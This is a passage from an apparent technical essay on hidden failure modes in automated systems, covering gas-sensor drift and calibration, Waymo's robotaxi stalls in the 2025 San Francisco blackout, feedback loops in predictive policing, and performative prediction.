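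A patch like the one in 2022 could not have solved this, because no other instrument could replace the camera for long. The laser measures only the distance to the ground. Software can calculate speed by adding up the IMU's acceleration readings, but the errors in those readings add up too. If the estimate of tilt is off by 1 degree, part of Martian gravity is counted as a sideways acceleration of about 0.065 metres per second squared. Over the 12 seconds between the loss of features and the landing, that error alone would throw the speed off by about 0.8 metres per second, more than the design limit of about 0.5 at touchdown. The investigators recommended that future helicopters have navigation systems that can handle terrain with few features.

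The helicopter's navigation system could detect its loss of information by counting the features it was tracking, but an ageing gas sensor gives no comparable warning as its readings drift.

### Sixteen gas sensors over three years

A metal-oxide gas sensor's electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts with its surface. Each sensor responds to many gases, so an electronic nose combines several different sensors and identifies a gas by the pattern of their responses. Over months, the surfaces age, and some of the substances they have been exposed to stay bound to them. The same gas under the same conditions then produces a different reading, which is called sensor drift.

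Some of this drift is active change. In *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020) say that every contact with a gas irreversibly alters the sensor. Using the sensor therefore wears it out, as fast rounds wear out the delivery robot's motors.

Vergara, Vembu and colleagues introduced what became a standard dataset for studying sensor drift in their paper *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). Over 36 months, they exposed the same 16 sensors to six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene) at many concentrations under tightly controlled conditions. The data are publicly available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository as the *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012). The dataset contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches ordered by time, and each measurement has 128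 numbers, eight per sensor.

The repository lists accuracies of 98.9 to 100 per cent for the first nine batches when a classifier is trained on part of a batch and tested on the rest. Accuracy drops when the classifier is tested on later batches. In *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on batch 1, which covers the first two months. It was right about 93 per cent of the time on other measurements from batch 1, but averaged only 38.7 per cent over batches 2 to 10. Guessing at random among the six gases would give about 17 per cent.

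Suppose that sensor A reads 100 and sensor B reads 50 for some amount of ethanol, and that both read 50 for acetone. If drift halves A's sensitivity, both sensors will read 50 for the ethanol too, so the classifier will identify it as acetone with full confidence.

When Kim and colleagues exposed the network to earlier drift by training it on all the batches before the one they tested, average accuracy rose to 89 per cent. Warner and colleagues got a similar average of 86.9 per cent with a plain network, leaving out toluene because several batches had none. Their accuracy was only 73.7 per cent on batch 10, which was collected six months after the previous data. They also trained networks on single batches and found that accuracy fell as the gap between the training batch and the test batch grew.

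### More gas or a more sensitive sensor

The difficulty is already there with one sensor and one gas. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not all those who drift are lost*, describe a sensor with a straight-line response by

x = β₀ + β₁y

where y is the concentration, x is the reading, β₀ is the baseline (the reading when there is no gas) and β₁ is the sensitivity. They attribute drift to changes in β₀ and β₁.

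Suppose a new sensor has a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 2 millivolts per part per million (ppm), so that 50 ppm of gas gives a reading of 100 millivolts. If the reading is later 110, the concentration may have risen to 55 ppm, or it may have stayed at 50 ppm while the sensitivity rose to 2.2 or the baseline rose to 10. One reading is not enough to determine all three values.

Collecting more readings from the same channel does not show whether the sensor or the gas has changed. If the sensitivity were 10 per cent higher and every concentration lower by the same factor, every reading would be identical. The agent needs a further assumption, for example that gas comes and goes in minutes while sensors change over months. One common technique relies on this and subtracts an earlier reading from the current one. *LDAC-Net* (2026) points out that subtraction suppresses slow drift but discards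 the absolute level, which also carries information about the substance. In the example, subtraction would remove the shift in baseline but not the change in sensitivity, so a step from clean air to 50 ppm would still come out as 110 instead of 100. It would also remove the signal from a real leak that built up as slowly as the drift.

Extra measurements can separate the explanations. The following readings, in millivolts, are what each explanation predicts for four possible tests:

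| Why the sensor reads 110 | In clean air | Same sample, diluted by half | Same sample, 10 ppm added | Known sample of 50 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More gas (55 ppm) | 0 | 55 | 130 | 100 |
| Higher sensitivity (2.2) | 0 | 55 | 132 | 110 |
| Higher baseline (10) | 10 | 60 | 130 | 110 |

Testing a gas detector in clean air shows whether its baseline has shifted, but not whether a higher reading comes from more gas or higher sensitivity. Diluting the sample doesn't help distinguish these, because the detector's response depends on concentration multiplied by sensitivity, so halving either has the same effect. Testing a known 50 ppm sample shows whether the gas level or the sensor has changed, but not whether the change in the sensor is in its baseline or its sensitivity. Measuring both clean air and the known sample determines the baseline and sensitivity, which is the usual two-point calibration.

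### What each test takes for granted

When the agent calibrates a sensor with a reference sample, it has to trust that the concentration on the label is right, that the sensor's response is a straight line between the two calibration points, and that the coefficients will hold until the next calibration.

Hurst and colleagues say that only calibration can ultimately correct drift, but they try to get more accuracy from each calibration. Their method models a sensor's baseline and sensitivity as smooth curves over time, fitted to past calibrations with more weight on the more precise ones. It uses the estimated baseline and sensitivity at each moment to convert a reading into a concentration with a margin of error. On sensors that measure oxygen dissolved in water, this cut the mean squared error by more than 20 per cent on average and by up to 90 per cent. Calibrating the most uncertain sensors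 more often, without increasing the total number of calibrations, cut the error by up to a further 15.7 per cent. The method assumes smooth drift, so if a sensor were suddenly poisoned between two calibrations, the method would fail for that sensor until the next calibration.

Adding a known amount of gas is a test action, in which the agent makes a known change to the world and watches the response. In the table, the reading rises by 20 or 22 millivolts. The agent doesn't need to know how much gas was there at first, but that amount has to stay steady during the test, and the noise has to be small enough for the agent to detect a 2-millivolt difference. The extra gas also wears the sensor a little more.

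Redundant sensors need neither the bottle nor the release of gas. If the readings of two sensors of different makes both rise by 10 per cent, more gas is the likelier explanation. If only one rises, at least one of the sensors has changed, and it takes a third sensor or other evidence to suggest which. This depends on the sensors drifting independently, because drift they share can look like gas. *Active Learning on Dynamic Clustering for Drift Compensation* notes that the array in the three-year dataset had four sensors of each of four commercial models. All 16 were exposed to the same gases over the same years. Ingenuity's spare accelerometers had been through the same freezing nights as the inclinometer, so they were not fully redundant either.

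### A dataset in which the date gave away the gas

Researchers can fall into the same confusion when they collect data. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, preprint 2021, journal article 2022) reports such a fault in a widely used benchmark. This benchmark is separate from the three-year dataset, though Vergara led the work on both. The benchmark was published in 2013 and contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made by 72 sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months.

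Dennler and colleagues saw from the recording times in the data files' names that the experimenters had tested the gases in blocks, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one trial to the next. The sensors' baselines drifted over the same months, so a baseline shows approximately when a recording was made, and in this dataset that is enough to identify the gas.

They then trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second of each trial. It identified the gas correctly in 94.3 per cent of test trials, even though the experimenters did not release the gas until 20 seconds into the trial. Subtracting the initial reading reduced its accuracy to chance at the start of the trial. Five seconds in, still before the release, accuracy was clearly above chance again because the drift within a trial also differed from block to block.

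For a fairer test, Dennler and colleagues picked three gases recorded close together in time, dropped the sensor that drifted most and used a less affected sensor board. With the initial reading subtracted, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33 per cent until the gas was released, then rose to a little over 60 per cent. Classifiers on the full dataset had reached nearly 100 per cent on ten gases. The smaller test was at a slight disadvantage because its board stood to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas. Dennler and colleagues still conclude that earlier work on the dataset very likely overstated its accuracy, and they list at least 17 publications that may be affected.

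The scores in the 17 papers were unlikely to reveal the problem. If a researcher splits the trials at random, training and test trials come from the same weeks, and a classifier that has learned the date does well on both. Splitting by time, as Kim and colleagues and Warner and colleagues did with the three-year dataset, removes most of that advantage. The accuracies of around 99 per cent within single batches lack this safeguard. They aren't necessarily inflated, but a check like Dennler's is harder because the three-year dataset contains only extracted features, not raw recordings. Dennler and colleagues praise the wind-tunnel team for publishing the raw data that exposed the problem. For future datasets, they recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the gases in random order.

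Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, provide a newer dataset that follows part of this advice. They measured three substances with 62 sensors on 39 days spread over a year. They covered every substance each day, so slow drift no longer coincides with a change of gas. The standard deviation of the sensors' baselines was 26 to 41 per cent of the mean over the year, but only about 1 per cent within a day. The order within the day was always the same, so the small drift within a day could still be mistaken for a difference between substances. However, they measured ethanol twice a day, so researchers can compare its earlier and later readings to see how much the time of day matters.

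### Correcting drift without labels

An operator who has to bring known gases to a detector every few weeks would rather have it correct itself, and many researchers have recently tried to correct drift with fewer of these samples or none.

Warner and colleagues gave their network a variable for the condition of the sensors. Before the network classifies a new sample, a second part of it processes labelled samples from each earlier batch in order and condenses them into ten numbers that describe how the sensors have been changing. This part gets no labelled samples from the current batch, so it has to extrapolate. Average accuracy rose from 86.9 to 88.2 per cent, and accuracy on the last batch rose from 73.7 to 76.3 per cent. The gain is modest, perhaps because there were at most nine earlier batches to learn from.

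*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) describes a system that uses no labels after its initial training. The system is a network of simulated neurons that communicate in spikes. After every sample, it treats the gas with the strongest response as the correct answer and adjusts its weights to match. This can follow a slow drift, provided that each gas's pattern moves only a little between samples compared with its distance from the other patterns. If sensor A's sensitivity dropped suddenly, ethanol's pattern would look like acetone's, and the system would train itself on the wrong answer.

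Dong and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than simpler versions of it under gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt change. The drift in these tests was mostly simulated, and each stage contained one sample of each of five gases, a balance that can't be counted on in a factory. For the three-year dataset, they report only the best-performing gas for each method, so their figures can't be compared with averages over all gases. The design also builds on a 2020 model of the olfactory system by Imam and Cleland, whose paper is one of the 17 on Dennler's list.

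Kim and colleagues' results are less encouraging for correction without labels. When their network adapted to later batches using its own confident classifications as labels, it averaged 37.5 per cent, slightly below the 38.7 per cent it averaged without adaptation. With correct labels for a fifth of each new batch, it reached 47.9 per cent, and a rival method with the same labels reached 49.5 per cent. With only five splits of the data, the comparison could not have reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. The pattern still fits the example with one sensor, since the labelled samples serve as a reference, while the unlabelled ones leave open whether the gas or the sensor has changed.

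Kim and colleagues' data preparation may have the same ambiguity. To remove drift, they subtracted each sensor's median reading within a batch, even for the network without adaptation. But the median also depends on the mix of gases in the batch. According to the counts in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013), ammonia accounts for 16 per cent of the measurements in batch 1 and 43 per cent in batch 2. A sensor's median could therefore shift between the two batches without any drift, and subtracting it would remove a real difference in the gases.

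## Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Their designers had planned for dark traffic signals, but the cars also relied on prompt responses from remote workers, and that evening the responses came too slowly. Nothing suggests that the cars' sensors had failed.

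### From the fire to the return of service

The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers without power, according to utility figures reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that traffic signals went dark as early as noon. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

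According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but city records show at least one early problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other units in. At about 3 pm, city dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. Around the same time, Waymo started recalling some cars because the power had failed at its own facilities.

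At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for remote help rose far above normal. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire truck on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the fire truck, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to the depot. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

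Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, as the CPUC defines them. It had at first refused to disclose the number, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Some of the 829 cars stopped more than once, so some later reports are wrong to give the figure as more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In about 60 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car.

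### A question for a person at a dark signal

Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explained what had happened. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The worker doesn't steer the car. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer.

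By this measure, the rule for dark signals mostly worked. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings, and Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing in March, puts the remote staff at 70 for about 3,000 cars nationwide. At the same hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars made more requests as they met more dark signals in the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. This only partly explains the timing, because the number of customers without power had peaked two hours before the surge.

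Before Waymo explained what had happened, outside experts suspected a different failure. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks, and that experts thought the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith raised the same possibility but labelled it speculation. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly, which could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

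In its filing, Waymo attributes the waits to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Poor reception may still have lengthened some waits, but outsiders can't easily check because the city has no access to Waymo's detailed records of where the cars stopped and for how long. Under either explanation, the cars could drive but were waiting for a response from outside. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

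### Ten requests an hour, then five hundred

A system can have plenty of spare capacity on average and still fail. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars, that each has a 1 per cent chance of needing help in any given hour, and that the remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour. The staff then get an average of 10 requests an hour.

If the cars need help independently of one another, the hourly number of requests usually stays close to 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance of 100 or more requests in an hour is less than one in 10⁶⁰, so a planner who assumed independence might think the staff was far too large.

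Now suppose a blackout raises every car's chance of needing help to 50 per cent. The staff get 500 requests in an hour and answer 100, which leaves 400 cars waiting. If the staff answer in order of arrival, the last car in line will wait four hours. Yet one such hour in a year raises the year's average from 10 requests an hour to less than 10.1, so a manager who watched only the average would hardly notice.

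The example leaves out that a waiting car doesn't send another request, so the backlog can't exceed the number of cars in the fleet. It also leaves out that the staff could answer the most urgent requests first, though they still couldn't answer 500 in an hour.

The assumption of independence fails because all the cars depend on the same power grid. The blackout is a hidden mode, like the market on the delivery robot's bridge, but it affects the whole fleet at once.

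Little about driving had changed for a single car. It could recognise a dark signal and apply the rule for it. But a request for help, which had usually brought a prompt answer, could now leave the car standing in the road for minutes. The car could not detect this with its cameras, because the delay came from other cars' requests. Waymo could have detected it by counting the requests, and according to the filing, it has since set up an alert that does this.

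During the blackout, Waymo's hotline, which the city relied on to get stuck cars moved, failed at the same time as the cars' own requests for help. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The county transportation authority's summary of the March hearing reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for the hotline's slow answers (SFCTA, 2026).

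There had been a warning in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. As in December, it took a text from the mayor to get the problem addressed.

### Stopped cars became part of the traffic

The taxis did not cause the power failure, but they did change the streets they were driving on. Waymo accepts that its waiting cars added to the congestion. Congestion could in turn stop other Waymo cars, and the filing lists waiting behind a stationary vehicle as a possible reason for the recorded stops.

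Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, answering the car behind it won't get either car moving. Somebody has to work out which car to free first, and Smith points out that this may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

The city identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The count is probably too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. Suspending the service couldn't clear the streets at once, because cars returning to the depot still had to get through the same traffic and dark signals. This may help explain why reports peaked after the suspension.

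Smith also questions whether stopping in a lane should count as a safe fallback. In the usual classification of automated driving, a level 4 system has to reach a safe condition without human help. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not may belong in level 3, where the system still depends on a person to take over.

Waymo was responsible for only part of the disorder. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls, about 40 per cent more than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Calls to the fire department rose by 58 per cent. Both main rail systems had to cut their services, and police directed traffic by hand. The city says it is hard to separate the effects of the stopped taxis from those of the outage.

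William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance to the Chronicle. He argued that the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. This is a good defence of the cars' driving, but it also implies that the check caused much of the trouble. Human drivers faced the same dark signals, and no doubt some drove badly, but they didn't have to wait in a shared queue for permission.

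If the check sometimes stops a car from driving into danger, removing it would add risk. Waymo's figures on stops don't show how many mistakes the remote workers caught, so they aren't enough to judge whether the check did more good than harm. The safety record that Waymo cited at the hearing, 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, isn't enough either, because it is an average over all conditions and could be correct even if the fleet handles a rare emergency badly.

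### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive the information they were missing, that the signals are dark because of a wider power failure, so they ask for fewer confirmations. In the made-up example, cutting each car's chance of asking from 50 to 10 per cent would reduce demand to 100 requests an hour, the most the staff could answer. Information about the power failure can replace hundreds of separate requests, though a car still has to judge the traffic at each intersection.

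At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents and its system for deciding which problems to handle first. They wouldn't say how many extra people it had hired. They also wouldn't commit to having the cars' software directly receive the city's notices of emergency scenes to avoid.

The city asked state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions. Three months later, the staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its trolleys, but the staff ruled this outside the scope of their review. They were checking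 whether Waymo's safety plan met existing requirements, not testing how the fleet would behave in another blackout. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers matters such as exemptions and reinstating permits, and doesn't list emergency plans among its topics.

State law goes further, requiring companies from 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator by hotline within 30 seconds. SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, would also give companies 5 minutes to move an obstructing car that can still drive, or 30 minutes if it needs towing or a field crew.

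### Fireworks and floods

Later in 2026, other shared causes stopped groups of Waymo cars. On 4 July, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of battery power and had to be towed. A battery that lasts through ordinary trips can run down when a jam holds many cars for hours, and each car that runs out makes the jam worse for the rest.

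On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the city. Waymo had reduced its fleet based on the forecast, but Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars still caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Waymo paused its service that morning. It withdrew its cars before the next storm, and Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported that this second pause began at 4 am on 23 November and had no set end.

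The fireworks and the floods didn't test the changes for blackouts, since marking dark signals doesn't help a car that has a flat battery or is on a flooded road. They do suggest that fixing one common cause of failure leaves others in place. Withdrawing the fleet covers more of these causes, but it depends on a warning, and a substation fire comes without one. Waymo would have to rely on its new alert and act on it quickly. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. In the made-up example, 100 cars would be waiting after the first 15 minutes.

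## Predictive policing and data shaped by its own predictions

A system that learns from its own records can change the data it will learn from next. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur. Commanders send patrols to those places, and whatever the patrols find goes into the records. Patrols record few incidents in places the software doesn't flag, because they are seldom sent there.

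### Drug records in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To check the records against a source that didn't come from the police, they estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same make-up as the real city. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

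Lum and Isaac then fed the records into an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest vendors of such software, had published. It borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks:

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λᵣ(t) is the expected rate of incidents in area r at time t, and μᵣ is the area's background rate. The sum covers past incidents at times tᵢ. Each one raises the forecast; θ sets the total size of the increase, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The areas with the highest forecasts get extra patrols the next day. The formula has no term for race, but in a simulation of 2011, black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

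In that simulation, patrols had no effect on the records. In another, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The forecasts for the targeted areas then diverged more and more from those for other areas.

The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, and the survey estimate places drug use where users live, which may not be where they use drugs. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the loop doesn't depend on the survey. Even representative records would become unrepresentative if extra patrols found extra crime.

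### One ball for each district

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to a model simple enough to prove results about. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn of balls marked A or B represents the crime record. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district it names. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball for that district goes into the urn.

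Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, and a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a crime in either. On nine days out of ten, the officer sees no crime and the urn stays the same. If the first crime the officer sees is in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the officer goes to A on two days out of three. The next recorded crime will therefore come from A with probability 2/3, although the districts are equally safe. If it does, the probability that the following one also comes from A rises to 3/4.

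| Crimes recorded | Possible urns (A balls : B balls) | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2:1, 1:2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3:1, 2:2, 1:3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 | 1/4 |

At every stage, all possible mixtures are equally likely. In the long run, the share of patrols that go to A settles at a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In half of all runs, one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

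Starting the urn with more balls makes the long-run shares more predictable but no more accurate. A's long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls for A and B. With 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will usually end up between 50 and 70 per cent, so an error in the old records is close to permanent. New data won't reveal the error, because if A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, it will also produce about 90 per cent of the recorded crimes, matching the prediction.

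If the crime rates differ, the outcome is worse and no longer depends on chance. Suppose a patrol sees a crime with probability 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52 per cent, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share goes to 100 per cent. This happens because B's share of the new balls is always a little above its share of the balls already in the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing. B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new balls when the urn is evenly split, and 90.8 per cent when it has 90 per cent of the urn.

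The proof describes what happens over infinitely many draws, and with rates this close, the urn shifts toward B extremely slowly. Ignoring chance, an urn that started with one ball of each kind would hold about 3.5 billion A balls by the time it had nine times as many B balls. Over any realistic period, chance in the early draws affects the mix far more than the extra percentage point of crime does.

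Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the gap in crime rates is larger and old incidents drop out of the data sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball in the urn had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every round, much as old incidents drop out of PredPol's training data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, though that area's crime rate would justify only 56.7 per cent of patrols.

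### Dropping most of the records

The crime record is distorted because the number of crimes that patrols find depends on both how much crime there is and how often they look. Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of patrol frequency by adding a second random draw between the districts. When an officer sees a crime, their method records it only if this draw picks the other district.

Suppose A gets 90 per cent of the patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10 per cent. The chance of adding a ball for A on a given day is the chance that the officer goes there (0.9), times the chance that he or she sees a crime (0.1), times the chance that the record is kept (0.1). For B it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9. Both are 0.009. If B's crime rate were 11 per cent, its chance would be 0.0099, so new balls for A and B would arrive in the ratio 10 to 11. The patrol shares cancel out, so the record moves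 towards the true ratio of crime rates from any starting point.

Survey statisticians have long used a similar correction, which weights each observation by one over the chance of making it. This keeps all the data, whereas the filter throws away 82 per cent of what the officer finds in the example with equal rates. Both corrections work only if every district has some chance of a patrol. If commanders sent officers only to the top-ranked districts, no reweighting could recover the crimes in the others.

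The filter works on the input data, so a police force could use it without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm in 300 simulated years of patrols. Without the filter, the split between the two areas varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right value. With it, the split stayed around the right value but was still noisy.

The proofs assume that an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate. The filter corrects for how often patrols visit, but not for how much crime they notice. If districts A and B have the same amount of crime but officers record twice as much of it in A, the corrected record will still show twice as much crime in A.

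### Reports from residents and a trial in Los Angeles

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report around 80 per cent of the crimes known to police, and police on the scene report about 6 per cent. Patrols don't directly influence calls from residents, so these calls should limit the feedback loop.

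In the urn model, reports from the public keep the split of patrols fairly close to the correct one. The correct share for the first of the two Oakland areas was 56.7 per cent. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area about 60 per cent of the patrols if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and about 57 per cent if discoveries have a weight of only 6 per cent. Drug possession is probably an unfavourable case for relying on reports, because it rarely has a victim who would call the police.

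This defence relies on residents everywhere reporting the same fraction of crimes. HRDAG replies that reporting also varies between neighbourhoods, so reports are biased too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. Districts where people reported less got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate. This bias comes from residents' reporting and can occur without a runaway loop.

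Field evidence is scarce. The Markup (2021) attributes this to vendors not releasing their raw data, and notes that Lum and Isaac's study did not involve predictions that police had received. The main field experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers got a map of 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and used reported crimes rather than arrests.

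*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested on days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts chose them. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent in the analysts'. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

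The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it can't show whether the analysts' patrols were already biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use. Officers in each division also used both kinds of map over the same months, so any distortion the algorithm introduced into the records was presumably also in the records the analysts used. The trial is good evidence against an immediate effect on who gets arrested for the crimes it covered, but weak evidence about the feedback loop between predictions and records.

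Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore suggests that the loop can affect traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, as well as algorithms like PredPol. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

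The urn model also leaves out deterrence. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4 per cent at the usual amount of patrol time on days when police used the algorithm's forecasts, and by 3.5 per cent on days when they used the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent crime, residents of a heavily patrolled district will have less to report, and its forecast will fall. A prediction that sends more patrols to a district may therefore raise its crime count, because officers see more of the crime there, or lower it, because the patrols prevent some.

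### Retraining towards a moving target

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They also showed when repeated retraining, the usual remedy for shifting data, settles on a stable model.

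Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that does best on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. They distinguish two goals, where ℓ is the loss on a piece of data Z:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has itself produced: θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ_PS).
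- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data it would itself produce: θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so retraining can stop only at a stable point.

Suppose a town publishes a forecast of attendance at its yearly festival, in thousands. People like big festivals, so attendance averages 10 plus half the forecast. The town forecasts 0 in the first year, then retrains each year to predict the previous year's attendance. Attendance is 10 in the first year, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third. The forecasts approach 20, which is stable because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Each round of retraining halves the remaining gap.

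With a factor of 1.5 instead of a half, the forecasts go 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 and keep growing without limit. With a factor of exactly 1, they rise by 10 every year. A forecast can also reduce what it predicts, as when a traffic warning makes drivers stay away. With a factor of −0.5, the forecasts go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle at about 6.7.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. The map D is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. (They measure the move by the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if it were a pile of earth.) The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its gradient changes with the model or the data. If

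ε < γ/β,

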